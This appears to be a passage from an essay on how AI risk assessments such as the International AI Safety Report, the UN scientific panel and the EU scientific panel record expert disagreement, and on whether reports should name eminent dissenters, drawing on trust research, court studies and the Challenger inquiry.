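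The vague sentence in these experiments resembles unattributed disagreement, which also leaves readers to guess how large the problem is. This suggests, though not strongly, that readers would lose less trust in the authors if a report counted the dissenters than if it said "some" experts disagreed. The evidence is limited because van der Bles and colleagues tested imprecise measurements, not disagreement among experts. Readers could react to a chart of ten coded opinions as they do to a numerical range or to a dispute, since it has features of both.

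*The impact of uncertainty communication on trust in its sources* (Dries, Schneider and colleagues, 2026) combined 28 studies and found that communicating uncertainty had no overall effect on trust in the source. Individually, 23 of the studies also found no effect. However, most of the 28 used invented communicators, and people may care more when a body they already rely on admits doubt.

An average of zero can also hide opposite reactions. The research review *Communicating uncertainty about facts, numbers and science* describes studies in which 25 to 49 per cent of participants took a range as a sign of honesty and competence, while 8 to 20 per cent took it as a sign of dishonesty and incompetence. Prior beliefs may explain part of the difference. Dries, McDowell and colleagues (2025), in *The effect of uncertainty communication on public trust depends on belief–evidence consistency*,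 found that admitting uncertainty harmed trust more when the evidence supported what people already thought. The union official might therefore resent the solvent committee's doubts while the manufacturer welcomed them. But when van der Bles and colleagues ran a test with migration statistics, people's attitudes to immigration did not change how they reacted to uncertainty.

### Does it matter who dissents?

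None of these experiments isolates the effect of naming a dissenter or of the dissenter's eminence. Koehler placed his economists' comments next to anonymous silhouettes, and van der Bles and colleagues did not study dissenters.

Two studies examined the sources of conflicting views. In the climate research that Northwestern University describes, false balance had the same effect regardless of the source of the contrarian view. Zhu, Shou and colleagues (2025), in *Conflictive Uncertainty*, compared people who contradict each other with people who are equally vague. In one experiment, 100 adults read two bloggers' estimates of how likely a new medicine was to work, along with similar estimates about a gamble, a share and a pair of headphones. In one version, both bloggers gave a range of 30 to 70 per cent. In the second, one blogger said 30 per cent and the other 70.

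Participants found the bloggers less credible and were less keen on the product or gamble when the bloggers contradicted each other, even though the possible values ran from 30 to 70 per cent in both versions. In a later experiment, contradictory information weakened people's preferences less when the researchers offset the loss of credibility. Doubts about the sources therefore seem to explain part of the effect of disagreement.

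This doesn't show what happens when one famous scientist opposes nine little-known specialists, because the sources on the two sides had the same standing. It also doesn't test the effect of naming dissenters, because the bloggers had first names whether they agreed or not.

Koehler considers two ways people might react to unfamiliar and complex subjects. They might pay more attention to credentials and dismiss a small minority, or they might take any conflict as proof that there is no consensus. A Nobel Prize would make a dissenter harder to dismiss, so an eminent dissenter could plausibly reduce belief in the majority's finding more than an unknown one would. The experiments described here can't show whether that happens.

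Researchers could test it by giving people different versions of the same report on the solvent:

1. Seven members support the finding and three don't, with the reasons of both sides.
2. The same text, with the names of the three dissenters.
3. The same text and names, with a note about Dr Marsh's Nobel Prize.

Any difference between versions 1 and 2 would be the effect of naming, and any difference between 2 and 3 would be the effect of eminence. Since Marsh's prize has nothing to do with kidneys, a large effect in version 3 would suggest that readers were giving the prize too much weight. Another version could mention Dr Okafor's long experience with kidney disease, to test whether readers respond as strongly to relevant experience.

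Such a study would have to be large. To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting an effect of size d, researchers need about 16/d² people per version. For an effect of 0.1, similar to the averages in the meta-analysis, that is

16 / 0.1² = 1,600 people.

Koehler aimed for 100 people per condition, far too few to detect an effect that small. But testing four versions would require only 6,400 people, and Kerr and colleagues surveyed more than that.

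### What divided courts can tell us

Studies of courts are a rough substitute for studies of scientific assessments, because judges in many countries sign their dissents and researchers can vary how united a court appears. Zink, Spriggs and Scott (2009) found that people were more willing to accept a US Supreme Court decision if they read that it was unanimous. Salamone (2014) found that the effect of the majority's size depended on how prominent the issue was. These experiments compare united courts with divided ones, so they don't separate the effect of naming the dissenting judges from the effect of the disagreement itself.

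Courts also differ from scientific panels in that a majority of judges settles what the law requires, at least until a later ruling or a new law. This probably changes how people react to dissent. Someone can accept a five-to-four ruling because she accepts the court's rules, even if she thinks the four were right. But toxicologists can't settle what a solvent does to the kidneys by voting, so a majority vote doesn't give her a similar reason to believe their finding. Experiments on courts are therefore better evidence of whether people accept decisions than of whether they believe findings.

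People may also explain disagreement among scientists differently from disagreement among judges. Many expect judges to differ because the law is open to interpretation and judges have political views. When scientists disagree, readers may instead suspect that the evidence is poor or that someone is incompetent, which would damage a report's authority more.

A dissent may help a court by showing the losing side that at least one judge took its argument seriously. The same could apply to scientific panels. The solvent's manufacturer might find an unwelcome report fairer if the report included the three members' objections, but the manufacturer could also use those objections in its next lawsuit.

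### When a finding later proves wrong

Nearly all these experiments measured people's reactions immediately after they read something. An assessment may influence policy for years, and some of its conclusions will turn out to be wrong. Admitting dissent could reduce trust slightly at first but protect the authors when that happens.

The best evidence on this question concerns uncertainty rather than dissent. *Uncertainty communication, trust and health promotion* describes a study by Batteux and colleagues in which trust fell less after a claim proved wrong if the people who made it had admitted at the start that it was uncertain.

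Dissent might protect trust in the same way, but it could also give critics evidence that someone had warned the committee. The 2010 minority opinion on bisphenol A, for example, showed that the European panel had considered the doubts about low doses, but also that it had kept the old limit despite them. Readers could reasonably draw either conclusion, and Batteux and colleagues' result doesn't show which is more common.

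The public seems to approve of scientific argument in principle. In German surveys from 2020, reported in *An anchor in troubled times*, about two-thirds of respondents agreed that controversies between scientists over COVID-19 were helpful because they helped the right results to prevail. Only 5 per cent disagreed in April and 10 per cent in November. But the wording of the question included a good reason to welcome controversy, and the question didn't cover how people felt when experts disagreed about a rule that affected them.

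None of the experiments described here tests what happens when readers discover that a committee hid a disagreement. A simple calculation shows what researchers would need to measure. Let c be the trust that a committee loses by disclosing a split, and let h be the extra trust it loses if it hides the split and someone exposes it. If p is the probability of exposure, disclosure is better for trust when

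p × h > c.

Suppose that disclosure lowers credibility by 0.08, the average loss in Guo and colleagues' meta-analysis (though the true loss may be zero), and that exposure would lower it by 0.5, a figure invented for this example. Disclosure is then better if the chance of exposure is above 0.08 / 0.5 = 16 per cent. If exposure would lower credibility by only 0.1, the chance would have to be above 80 per cent.

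An institution that expects to publish assessments for decades has more reason to insist on disclosing disagreement than the experts who serve on any one committee. The members of the 1956 genetics panel benefited from looking united, but the panel had disbanded long before outsiders learned about the estimates it had left out. That left the academy that published the report to face the critics.

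## How have AI risk assessments recorded disagreement so far?

In May 2024 the first version of the International AI Safety Report printed one adviser's objections on a separate page, under his name. The February 2026 edition has no such page, and neither does the first report of the UN's scientific panel on AI. The EU's scientific panel on AI can issue formal warnings by majority vote.

### How the International AI Safety Report settles disputes

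Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist who won the Turing Award, chairs the report and appoints its writers and senior advisers. Governments and international organisations nominate a separate Expert Advisory Panel, which comments on drafts.

Under the UK government's 2024 rules for the first report, the chair and his staff first look for a text that all the panel members can accept. If they cannot find one, the chair decides. The panel then sees a near-final draft, and any member who still disagrees can have their view noted in a footnote or an appendix.

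Members of the AI panel can't block its report and can only threaten to put their objections on record. At the US National Academies, every member has to approve the text, so a dissatisfied member can hold out for changes. Members of the AI panel have less individual influence, but a single government can't force everyone else to soften a sentence, as can happen at the IPCC.

The interim *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI* (Bengio, 2024) had 75 expert contributors: the chair, 16 writers, 26 senior advisers and 32 panel members. The panel members had the right to a published objection, but the writers and senior advisers did not, even though many were leading AI researchers. Some of the panel members worked for government departments, including the American member, who was from the Department of Commerce. The rules give no reason for this difference in rights. Governments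 had commissioned the report but had no veto over it, so the right to a published objection may have been a compromise.

The report also carries a disclaimer that it does not represent the views of the chair, any individual contributor or any government. This meets the historian John Beatty's condition for an honest joint statement, that readers know it may not match each expert's own view. But the disclaimer applies to every sentence, so readers can't tell which findings the contributors doubted.

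### One dissenter in May 2024

The interim report's "Differing views" page has two entries, both from Ciarán Seoighe, Ireland's panel member. In the first, he objected that the general tone was "excessively negative". He thought the language could suggest that humanity's outlook was bleak whatever anyone did, and that this could weaken the report's influence on policymakers.

In the second entry, he asked for future editions to also cover how generative AI affects education, democracy and the information people receive, the different ways governments could regulate it, and human rights assessments carried out before developers build a system. He called the absence of these human rights assessments a significant omission.

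Seoighe did not dispute any specific risk estimate. For example, he did not claim that the report exaggerated the chance of "loss of control", in which AI systems act outside human control and people can't regain it. Bengio could have satisfied both objections without changing any of the report's findings.

The interim report also covered larger scientific disagreements. Computer Weekly's *Report highlights disagreement among experts on AI safety* describes its range of opinions on how likely extreme risks are, including large-scale unemployment, AI-enabled terrorism, and loss of control. The article doesn't name anyone on either side. The "Differing views" page identified who disliked the tone, but not who thought loss of control was unlikely.

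Even Seoighe's name could mislead readers about where the objections came from. He was deputy director general of Science Foundation Ireland, a public body that funds research. In Silicon Republic's *‘The stakes are high’: Global AI safety report highlights risks* (2025), he described his role as connecting Ireland's AI experts to the report, and said they had been particularly vocal about human rights. The second objection therefore came at least partly from people whose names are not on the page, so looking up Seoighe's background would not help a reader judge it.

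Business Post's *UK-led AI risk report will avoid ‘late scramble’ on safety* reports that he considered the project crucial to avoiding a late rush to regulate AI, though an official who saw only the "Differing views" page might have taken him for a sceptic.

Seoighe told Silicon Republic that later versions had dealt with Ireland's objections about human rights, and that Susan Leavy, an AI ethicist at University College Dublin, had joined the core writing group. This is his own account, and Bengio had already planned to broaden the next report. In a note at the end of the interim report, Bengio promised more on topics such as AI's environmental effects and unequal access to its benefits. Human rights was not among his examples, so the Irish objection plausibly made a difference. A private comment might have worked just as well, but outsiders could not then have checked whether the next edition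 responded to it.

The other 31 panel members had no objections noted. They may have been satisfied, or they may have thought their disagreements were too small to publish.

### What had changed by 2026

The full report came out in January 2025. According to the UK government's web page introducing the report, *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025), the authors followed the agreed principles and procedures, so panel members should still have been able to have their views noted.

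Seoighe told Silicon Republic at the time that some of the experts thought people could lose control of AI fairly soon, while others thought this could be decades away. Much of the disagreement was over how far and how quickly such risks might develop. Knowing this helps an official, because people who disagree only about timing can still agree to start preparing. Seoighe did not say how many experts held each view. Surveys of AI researchers show roughly how opinion is divided in the field, but not among the report's own contributors.

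The second edition, by Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), lists no "Differing views" page in its contents. According to the report, the advisory panel provided "technical feedback only", and the writing team, led by the chair, had full discretion over the content and used reviewers' comments where it thought appropriate. This description does not mention a right to have an objection noted.

There are at least three possible explanations. The 2024 rules covered only the first report and called for a review before any later one, so the right may have lapsed. It may also have continued without anyone using it, or the writers may have resolved every objection. Readers can't tell these apart. Bengio and colleagues could have settled the matter with one sentence, such as *Panel members could have differing views noted, and none asked to.*

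The second edition also covers less than the first. It concentrates on "emerging risks" from the most advanced systems and drops the 2025 report's coverage of bias, privacy, copyright and environmental effects. Bengio and colleagues intend it to complement assessments of broader concerns such as human rights, including the UN panel's. It still covers manipulation, jobs and human autonomy, but the narrower scope goes against what Ireland asked for in 2024. Readers can tell this because Ireland's earlier objection is on record, but they can't tell whether it objected again.

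Bengio and colleagues dealt with uncertainty about the future of AI by describing three scenarios. Progress could slow or stop by 2030 because of shortages of data or energy, continue at its recent rate, or speed up dramatically if AI systems begin to accelerate AI research. They also drew on forecasts by the Forecasting Research Institute and scenarios from the OECD. An official planning for 2030 probably gains more from the reasons behind each scenario than from a list of who believes it. But the executive summary calls all three plausible without giving their probabilities, so the official still has to guess how much to spend on preparing for each.

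Compared with the 2024 membership, the 2026 list of countries and organisations that nominated panel members adds the OECD and leaves out the United States. The words "including from" introduce the list, so it may be incomplete, and it gives no reason for omitting the United States.

A country that does not take part leaves less of a record than one that takes part and objects. Under the 2024 rules, each government decided whether to nominate a panel member. A government that declined because it rejected the findings would have no member to write a footnote. If it declined for political or financial reasons, outsiders might wrongly assume that its scientists disagreed with the report. Publishing a list of the governments that declined, with any reasons they gave, would prevent some of this confusion.

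### The UN panel's "broad consensus"

The UN panel had to work quickly and had no procedures to start from. Its 40 members first met on 3 March 2026, according to the United Nations, and published their preliminary report on 1 July. Oweke explains that a meeting of all member governments decides the IPCC's rules, whereas the UN panel's two co-chairs and up to three vice-chairs have to write their own rules and then apply them.

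The United Nations disclaimer, which excuses members from endorsing every point, doesn't define "broad consensus" or explain what a member who disagrees can do.

Bengio co-chairs the panel with Maria Ressa, a journalist who won the Nobel Peace Prize. At the launch, Ressa called the report "the floor of our concern, not the ceiling" and "the minimum we all agree on", according to an automatic transcript of the United Nations' *Hybrid briefing by the UN Secretary-General*. She said that when 40 people have to agree, they move towards the centre, and that the most contested findings need the most evidence and negotiation.

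Ressa's remark that all 40 members agreed with everything in the report doesn't quite fit the disclaimer, which would not need to excuse members from endorsing every point if they all did. The disclaimer is probably more reliable, since Ressa was speaking to journalists at an airport.

If the panel did settle for the minimum that every member would accept, the text would say that AI *may* cause a catastrophe without better safeguards, even if 39 of the 40 members were willing to write *probably*. It would say the same if only one member preferred the stronger word. The executive summary uses this kind of language when it warns that the gap between AI's capabilities and the methods for managing its risks "may lead to catastrophic outcomes". Readers can't tell whether most members hold that view or whether a few of them kept the others from going further.

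Ressa's account suggests that the panel left out opinions more alarming than those it printed. Some members may instead have found the draft too alarming, as Seoighe did with the interim safety report in 2024.

The panel is supposed to document disagreements, but the report's table of contents has a section on gaps in the evidence and none on disagreements. An official could pay for research to fill a gap in the data, but more research may not settle a disagreement about how to interpret data that experts already have.

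The co-chairs were more forthcoming at the briefing. Bengio said that some researchers think AI progress has already reached a plateau, while others see a good chance that its exponential growth will continue. He saw no evidence of a plateau, but accepted that companies' progress could stall as soon as the following month. He also said that economists who reach different conclusions about AI typically do so because they disagree about how capable it will become.

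Bengio's point about economists shows how a report can explain a disagreement without naming anyone. A labour ministry that knows what the dispute depends on can follow AI progress instead of waiting for the economists to agree. His remark about the plateau is less satisfactory, because he was summarising a view he doesn't share. A researcher who believes in the plateau might have offered evidence for it.

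The panel will have further chances to set out its disagreements. The United Nations (2026) expects the panel's first comprehensive report in 2027, and the panel can also publish shorter briefs on particular themes. Oweke notes that these briefs get less scientific scrutiny than the annual reports. If a few specialists write a brief and publish it in the name of all 40 members, the other members will need a way to record their disagreement even more.

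### Is the UN panel independent?

Tucker and colleagues object that the panel hasn't shown it is independent of governments or industry. One of the critics, Virginia Dignum, sat on the UN advisory body that recommended creating such a panel.

Tucker and colleagues point out that the panel's preliminary report names its funders (Germany, Japan, Spain and the Omidyar Network Fund) but not the amounts they gave or any conditions they set. The UN says members must disclose their interests, but Tucker and colleagues found no individual declarations in the report. They also think the report gives too much prominence to the most advanced AI and to catastrophic risk, an emphasis they note matches the research interests of some of the best-known members. They object that readers can't tell whether the whole panel considered these risks the most important or whether the emphasis resulted from the choice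 of members, though they don't question those members' integrity.

A rule for disagreements would answer part of this criticism. Oweke reports that four of the 40 members have their main jobs at large American technology companies. Those four could keep out a finding their employers disliked if any member can block a sentence, but not if a two-thirds majority is enough, because the other 36 could supply the 27 votes needed. "Broad consensus" could mean either rule. Neither Oweke nor Tucker and colleagues claim that anyone has blocked a finding this way, but readers cannot check whether it has happened.

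Tucker and colleagues slightly overstate their case by quoting the disclaimer as "no member endorses every point". The actual wording is that no member is *expected* to endorse every point, so all 40 may do so.

They also want the panel to publish meeting summaries and records of its deliberations. Publishing the records would be riskier than printing competing views with the reasons for each. When the US Federal Reserve began publishing transcripts of its policy discussions, newer members asked fewer questions. A summary that lists only the topics discussed, like those of the US National Academies, would probably do much less harm than a full record. But readers would learn little from it about who disagreed or why.

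### The Oxford proposal for footnotes of dissent

Before the General Assembly created the panel, a group at Oxford had proposed a more detailed procedure. Morse, Trager and Lall (2025), in *AIGI Proposal for UN Independent Scientific Panel on AI*, wanted experts to write the reports and a council of governments to approve the main one each year. Their plan would have let several groups publish a dissent:

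| Group | Members | How it would decide | Who could publish a dissent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advisory council | 40 governments | Consensus if possible, otherwise a two-thirds majority | Any one government, in a footnote |
| Expert committee | 15 to 20 experts | Consensus on the annual report | No individual right, but the report should include all credible positions |
| Four working groups | 15 to 20 experts each | Consensus | No individual right, but their reports should include all credible positions |
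| Industry and civil society councils | Number not fixed | Unanimity to add a footnote | Each council as a whole |

Suppose one government objects to a sentence about loss of control. At the IPCC, the other governments might have to weaken the sentence to get the report approved. Under the Oxford plan, the objecting government would need 26 allies to change it. Without them, it could only add a footnote, and the experts' sentence would stand. Morse and colleagues compared this to a treaty reservation, which lets a country sign a treaty while rejecting part of it. They thought voting suited a panel that has to report every year, because such a panel could not spend as long as the IPCC does reaching agreement.

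The plan handles a single stubborn government well but a large group of them less well. Any 27 governments could rewrite a sentence that every expert supported, and the experts would have no right to add their own footnote. The rule about "all credible positions" would give an expert in the minority some protection, but in practice the other experts on the committee would probably decide which positions are credible. IPCC authors have the same power over their colleagues' views.

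The General Assembly gave governments no such vote. At the launch of the preliminary report, Bengio defended the separation of science from policy. He argued that people distort the truth when they mix it with what they want, citing the political wrangling over IPCC summaries as an example. The separation protects the panel's findings from governments, but the resolution that dropped the governments' footnotes did not give the 40 experts a right to add their own.

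### The EU's panel votes

The EU's panel advises the officials who enforce the AI Act, the EU's main law on AI. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/454* (2025) sets the panel's rules. The panel can have up to 60 members, and it can send the EU's AI Office a "qualified alert", a formal warning about a general-purpose AI model. Because an alert could have serious consequences for the model's provider, at least a simple majority of the members must support it, which is 31 on a full panel. The member in charge of the task needs the support of a third of the panel, or 20 members on a full panel, to ask the Commission to demand information from a company.

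The panel writes its own detailed rules, including those on voting, and the Commission must publish them. The rules must allow a "silence procedure", in which a proposal normally passes unless someone objects before a deadline. This saves time, but it counts a member who never read the proposal as a supporter.

The regulation's chapter on how the panel operates also requires the Commission to publish the members' names, their declarations of interest and most of the panel's opinions. It does not mention vote tallies or dissenting opinions, though the panel could provide for them in its own rules. EU laws on food safety and medicines do require the agencies to disclose disagreement among their experts.

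The lack of a required tally matters most for close votes. If 31 members support an alert and 29 oppose it, the AI Office should investigate more carefully before acting than if all 60 agree. The reasons might contain trade secrets, which the Commission could not publish, but the vote count would not. The panel could give the tally without names if members feared pressure from the company.

The EU's scientific panel on AI may soon have to vote on hard cases. The European Commission's web page *AI scientific panel* lists 60 members and reports a special meeting on 9 October 2026. The agenda covered incidents in which people had lost control of AI models, whether people can still monitor what models are doing, and AI that helps to improve itself. In January 2025, Seoighe described loss of control as something that might be decades away. By late 2026 the panel was discussing actual incidents,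 though these may not have resembled the permanent loss of control that worries some researchers.

### The same experts on several panels

Agreement among these bodies would be weaker evidence than it appears, because some experts serve on more than one of them. Bengio chairs the International AI Safety Report, co-chairs the UN panel and belongs to the EU's panel. Two senior advisers to the 2026 safety report, Teresa Ludermir and Bernhard Schölkopf, are also on the UN panel. Maksym Andriushchenko, Fredrik Heintz and Charlotte Stix, who also contributed to that report, are on the EU's panel.

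Some overlap in membership is hard to avoid because governments want leading specialists and there are few of them. But if all three bodies warned about loss of control, an official should not treat this as three independent judgements. The FDA's old voting procedure had a similar problem, because ten votes cast in turn could reflect the opinions of only two people. Published membership lists let readers find the overlap, but only a record of individual opinions would show how many different people supported the warning.

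## Should AI risk assessments name the eminent experts who disagree?

Naming a famous dissenter gives readers someone to look up and question. It may also lead them to judge the evidence by the fame of the people who disagree about it. Much of the philosophical case for publishing disagreement supports publishing reasons and numbers rather than names, so naming dissenters requires a separate justification.

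### The case for naming

John Beatty, who studied the 1956 genetics panel, and Alfred Moore argue in *Should We Aim for Consensus?* (2010) that a lack of unanimity is no reason to doubt a group of scientists. They think a conclusion gets its authority from the quality of the deliberation behind it, which improves when there is a minority that the others can't brush aside. Gibson (2015), in *Scientists speaking with one voice*, quotes what they would want a group to show:

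- It tested its position against a worthy alternative.
- The minority felt that the others had heard them and treated them as equals.
- The minority still agreed to let the position stand as the group's.

A panel can show that it considered a rival argument by printing the argument without a name. But only the dissenters know whether they felt heard, and the majority could have written an anonymous sentence saying that they did. A statement signed by the dissenters is much better evidence. As Beatty points out in *Consensus*, the IPCC's kind of consensus reveals little about what individual members think, so it can't replace a signed statement.

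Dellsén, in *Consensus versus Unanimity*, argues that a little dissent can even make a finding more credible. When every expert agrees, one possible explanation is that most of them simply followed the majority. Suppose a committee of ten judges a claim that is equally likely to be true or false. There is a 30 per cent chance that nine members copy the tenth, and otherwise all ten judge independently. Anyone who judges independently is right 70 per cent of the time. The probability of ten yes votes is then

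- if the claim is true: 0.3 × 0.7 + 0.7 × 0.7¹⁰ = 0.230
- if the claim is false: 0.3 × 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.3¹⁰ = 0.090.

A unanimous yes therefore makes the claim 0.230 / (0.230 + 0.090) = 72 per cent likely to be true. A vote of nine to one in favour makes it more than 99 per cent likely, because the one no vote shows that the members weren't copying one another.

The example exaggerates the effect, since one stubborn member of a real committee can dissent while the other eight copy each other's views. Dellsén's argument also concerns marginal dissent, but experts are much more divided about the largest AI risks. Readers can make this inference from the count alone, provided they believe that members were free to disagree.

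Dang (2023), in *Minority Reports*, argues more directly for names. She worries mainly that companies or other powerful groups could use minority reports to cast doubt on sound findings, as the tobacco industry did with biased research. She wants both majority and minority to sign, so that the public can see who is involved. Miller discusses a proposal that dissent is inappropriate when scientists act in bad faith and the accepted view would cost them or their sponsors money. Other philosophers dispute that test, but outsiders can't apply it at all without names. A financial interest doesn't make someone wrong, though, and an AI company's employee may have seen evidence that nobody else has.

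Dang doesn't expect many dissents. Between 1977 and 2013, panels convened by the US National Institutes of Health produced more than 160 reports on disputed medical questions, and only three included a minority report. The panels may rarely have disagreed, or members may have felt they shouldn't dissent. Dang acknowledges that scientists are still under strong pressure to reach consensus.

Leaving famous dissenters out of an AI assessment also wouldn't stop the minister who reads it from hearing about them. Bengio and Yann LeCun, another of the best-known researchers in the field, argued on opposite sides of a public debate in Toronto in 2023 about whether AI threatens human existence. In *Consilience convergence and consensus*, Hawks reports communication researcher Kathleen Hall Jamieson's observation that opponents can easily discredit a claim of consensus by finding some scientists who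 disagree. Opponents would have less to reveal if the assessment had already named those scientists and answered them.

Andy Stirling, who had sat on British advisory committees, argued more broadly in *Keep it complex* (2010) that experts should set out several reasonable interpretations of the evidence, with the assumptions behind each. He compared 63 studies of the health and environmental costs of different energy sources. Many gave tiny ranges of uncertainty or none, but together they could justify almost any ranking of the technologies, so an official who read only one study would have been far too confident.

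British civil servants told Stirling that results presented in this way would be "absolutely no use", but when he finally showed some to Mo Mowlam, the minister responsible, she liked having the alternatives laid out. He also worked on a 2003 review of genetically modified crops that published its members' differing views. He thought supporters and critics cooperated better because neither side had to win. Both cases support giving ministers the competing arguments. Among his examples, only the Bank of England's interest-rate committee, which publishes its members' individual recommendations, clearly supports adding names.

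### The case for leaving names out

Committee members can also face personal attacks. The minutes of the crop review recorded covert attempts to damage the career of one member, who was Stirling himself. Anonymity in the published report might not have protected him, because people close to a committee usually know who thinks what. But publishing names makes it easier for everyone else to attack the people named, as Leonard Evans did when he called one of the fuel-economy dissenters a zealot.

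Debate about the dissenter may replace debate about the evidence. This is more likely when the dissenter is eminent, because a journalist can write "Nobel laureate rejects AI warning" without understanding the objection. Fame can mislead other scientists too. Dellsén recalls that in the early 1900s the renowned French physicist René Blondlot announced a new form of radiation, which he called N-rays. The rays did not exist, but several of his colleagues also reported seeing them, presumably because of his standing.

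The philosopher Stephen John, in *Epistemic trust and the ethics of science communication* (2018), denies that scientists have any basic obligation to be transparent, open, sincere or honest. Moore's *Transparency and the Dynamics of Trust and Distrust* (2018) sets out John's reasoning. A layperson who accepts a scientific finding relies on two beliefs: that she should accept whatever meets scientific standards, and that scientists' institutions work well enough for their claims to meet those standards. Most people who reject climate science doubt the institutions. They judge the institutions by a mistaken picture of how good science works, so seeing more of the process can make them distrust sound findings.

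John's example is the 2009 leak of climate scientists' emails. In one, a scientist promised to keep two papers out of the next IPCC report "somehow". Moore writes that closer inspection revealed nothing like fraud, but many readers thought otherwise. A laureate's name on a dissent could have a similar effect on readers who expect good scientists to agree.

John would let scientists gloss over complications if that leads the public to sounder beliefs. Moore replies that this works only on people who already trust the scientists and don't know what they are doing. If those people find out, they have a new reason for distrust. Glossing over complications would be an especially poor strategy for AI risk, where the leading figures argue in public. Kelsall, in *The trust-based communicative obligations of expert authorities*, also rejects John's position. Moore adds that people rarely judge experts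 on their own. They rely on journalists, politicians or campaigners, as many people affected by AIDS relied on the activist group ACT UP to scrutinise medical research. A minister's scientific adviser could do the same for the minister if an assessment named a dissenter, by looking up her work and telephoning her.

John could answer that an assessment can leave out names without deceiving anyone. If it prints every serious objection and the number of members who share it, the public learns how far the experts disagree and has no celebrity to follow. This argument seems to deserve more weight than his general case against transparency, and Moore's reply doesn't address it. The adviser could still meet the dissenter privately if the panel agreed to put them in touch. The public couldn't check the dissenter for conflicts of interest, but the panel could partly make up for that by publishing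 every member's interests.

### What Feynman's name added

The space shuttle Challenger broke apart just after launch in January 1986, killing all seven people aboard. The Nobel Prize-winning physicist Richard Feynman sat on the presidential commission that investigated. He signed its main report, so the appendix he added under his own name was a personal statement and not a dissent from the commission's findings.

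Feynman, in *Personal Observations on Reliability of Shuttle*, asked why people at NASA disagreed so much about the chance of losing a shuttle. Working engineers put it at roughly 1 in 100 and managers at 1 in 100,000. If the managers were right, NASA could launch a shuttle every day for almost 300 years and expect to lose only one. The estimates for the main engines alone varied almost as widely:

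| Source of the estimate | Chance of failure |
|---|---|
| An independent engineer advising NASA | 1 or 2 in 100 |
| Engineers at NASA's Marshall centre | 1 in 300 |
| Engineers at the manufacturer | 1 in 10,000 |
| NASA management | 1 in 100,000 |

Feynman compared these with the engines' record. They had failed seriously about 16 times in 250,000 seconds of running, but only three times in the second half of that period. He guessed that at least one more surprise would come in the next 250,000 seconds. Each engine runs for about 500 seconds per mission, so the chance was

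500 / 250,000 = 1 in 500 per engine per mission,

before he counted the problems that engineers already knew about.

Anyone can redo this calculation without knowing who wrote it. Feynman identified most of the engineers only by their employer, and this did not weaken his argument. Reporters wanted to hear from Feynman, but his figures for the booster rockets came from Louis Ullian, a safety officer who had found 121 failures in nearly 2,900 rocket flights. NASA officials had argued that the true risk was much lower for a vehicle with a crew.

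Feynman's fame also gave him bargaining power. He threatened to take his name off the main report unless the commission printed his appendix unchanged and dropped a recommendation that the government keep supporting NASA. The commission printed the appendix and turned the recommendation into a milder closing remark. A little-known member could have made the same threat, but the commission would have had less to lose.

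After Challenger, NASA flew the shuttle 110 more times and lost one, Columbia, in 2003. The chance of losing at least one shuttle in those flights was 67 per cent (1 − 0.99¹¹⁰) if the risk per flight was 1 in 100, and about 0.1 per cent if it was 1 in 100,000. The record fits the engineers' figure of 1 in 100 far better, though the test isn't exact because NASA had redesigned the boosters in the meantime.

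Feynman's prize was for quantum physics, which is as unrelated to rockets as Dr Marsh's prize is to kidneys, but it led people to read a calculation they could check. If he had written only that he considered the shuttle dangerous, he might have received just as much attention, but readers couldn't have judged whether he deserved it.

### Hinton, Bengio and LeCun

Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Yann LeCun shared the 2018 Turing Award, computing's most prestigious prize, for their work on the neural networks behind today's AI. People often cite them to show that even the field's founders disagree about its dangers.

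Hinton left Google in 2023 to speak freely about AI risk. In December 2024 he told BBC radio that he put the chance of AI wiping out humanity within 30 years at 10 to 20 per cent. He and Bengio both signed a one-sentence statement in 2023 that called reducing the risk of extinction from AI a global priority. At the UN panel's launch in July 2026, Bengio said he saw no sign that AI progress had plateaued. LeCun told the *Wall Street Journal* in October 2024 that the idea of AI threatening humanity was "complete B.S." He has long argued that language models won't lead to human-level intelligence, and he expects engineers to build safety into the systems that replace these models.

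Hinton's and LeCun's statements are from 2024, a long time ago in this field, so an assessment shouldn't present them as current opinions without asking both men again. It also shouldn't treat their statements and Bengio's as answers to the same question. Hinton gave a probability for a set period, Bengio signed a statement about priorities, and LeCun dismissed a general idea. The safety report that Bengio chairs can't be used as a source for his views, because its disclaimer states that it doesn't represent the views of the chair.

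Two of the three 2018 Turing Award laureates are worried and one isn't, but this doesn't show that two-thirds of AI researchers are worried. The award committee chose the three for related achievements, not for their ability to forecast risk, and they have influenced each other for decades. LeCun worked in Hinton's group in the 1980s. The result also depends on which prize is used. A count of Nobel laureates would include Hinton, who won the physics prize in 2024, but not the other two.

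Three people would be too few even if someone had picked them at random. If a share p of researchers is worried, the chance that exactly two out of three are worried is

3 × p² × (1 − p).

| Share of researchers who are worried | Chance of a two-to-one count |
|---|---|
| 10% | 3% |
| 26% | 15% |
| 51% | 38% |
| 67% | 44% |
| 90% | 24% |

A two-to-one count is thus almost as likely when half the field is worried as when two-thirds is, and it would be unsurprising if 90 per cent were. The 26 and 51 per cent in the table come from the latest AI Impacts survey, in which 26 per cent of respondents put the chance of extinction or similar disempowerment at 25 per cent or more, and 51 per cent put it at 10 per cent or more. Whether a quarter or half of researchers count as "worried" therefore depends on which threshold is used.

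Hinton's estimate of 10 to 20 per cent is close to the survey's median answer of 10 per cent and its average of 18, though the survey question, unlike his estimate, had no 30-year limit. About a quarter of respondents answered 1 per cent or less, so LeCun is in a sizeable minority. Despite its low response rate, the survey is a much better guide to opinion in the field than the views of the three laureates.

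The names do have some use. A reader who knows that LeCun worked for Meta for more than a decade and then founded an AI company can consider whether that affects his judgement. She can ask the same about Bengio, who runs a non-profit devoted to building safer AI. But she cannot determine from either fact whether language models can learn to plan, which is closer to what the two scientists disagree about.

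### Members and outsiders

Hinton was a senior adviser to the 2025 edition of Bengio's report, and LeCun was not. An assessment that listed the three as split two to one would mix contributors with someone who never took part.

A panel member has accepted the panel's rules on publishing opinions. She has seen the drafts, heard the other members' arguments and answered the same question as they did, and she can correct any misstatement of her view before publication. An outsider may have had no part in this process and may first learn that the report names him when a journalist calls. The panel may have taken his words from an interview about extinction and printed them beside a finding about job losses. The panel's staff chose him over hundreds of others without asking him, perhaps because he is famous or easy to refute.

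Leaving outsiders out altogether would also be a mistake. If whoever appointed the panel chose people who already agreed, the most important objections would come from elsewhere. The panel can cite those objections as it cites any other research, which still names the author but draws attention to the argument. For example, the report could say *Vance (2025) argues that current systems fail at tasks that take more than a few days*, which readers can check. If it instead says *Turing Award winner Vance rejects the panel's finding*, readers have no argument to check, and Vance may never have read the finding.

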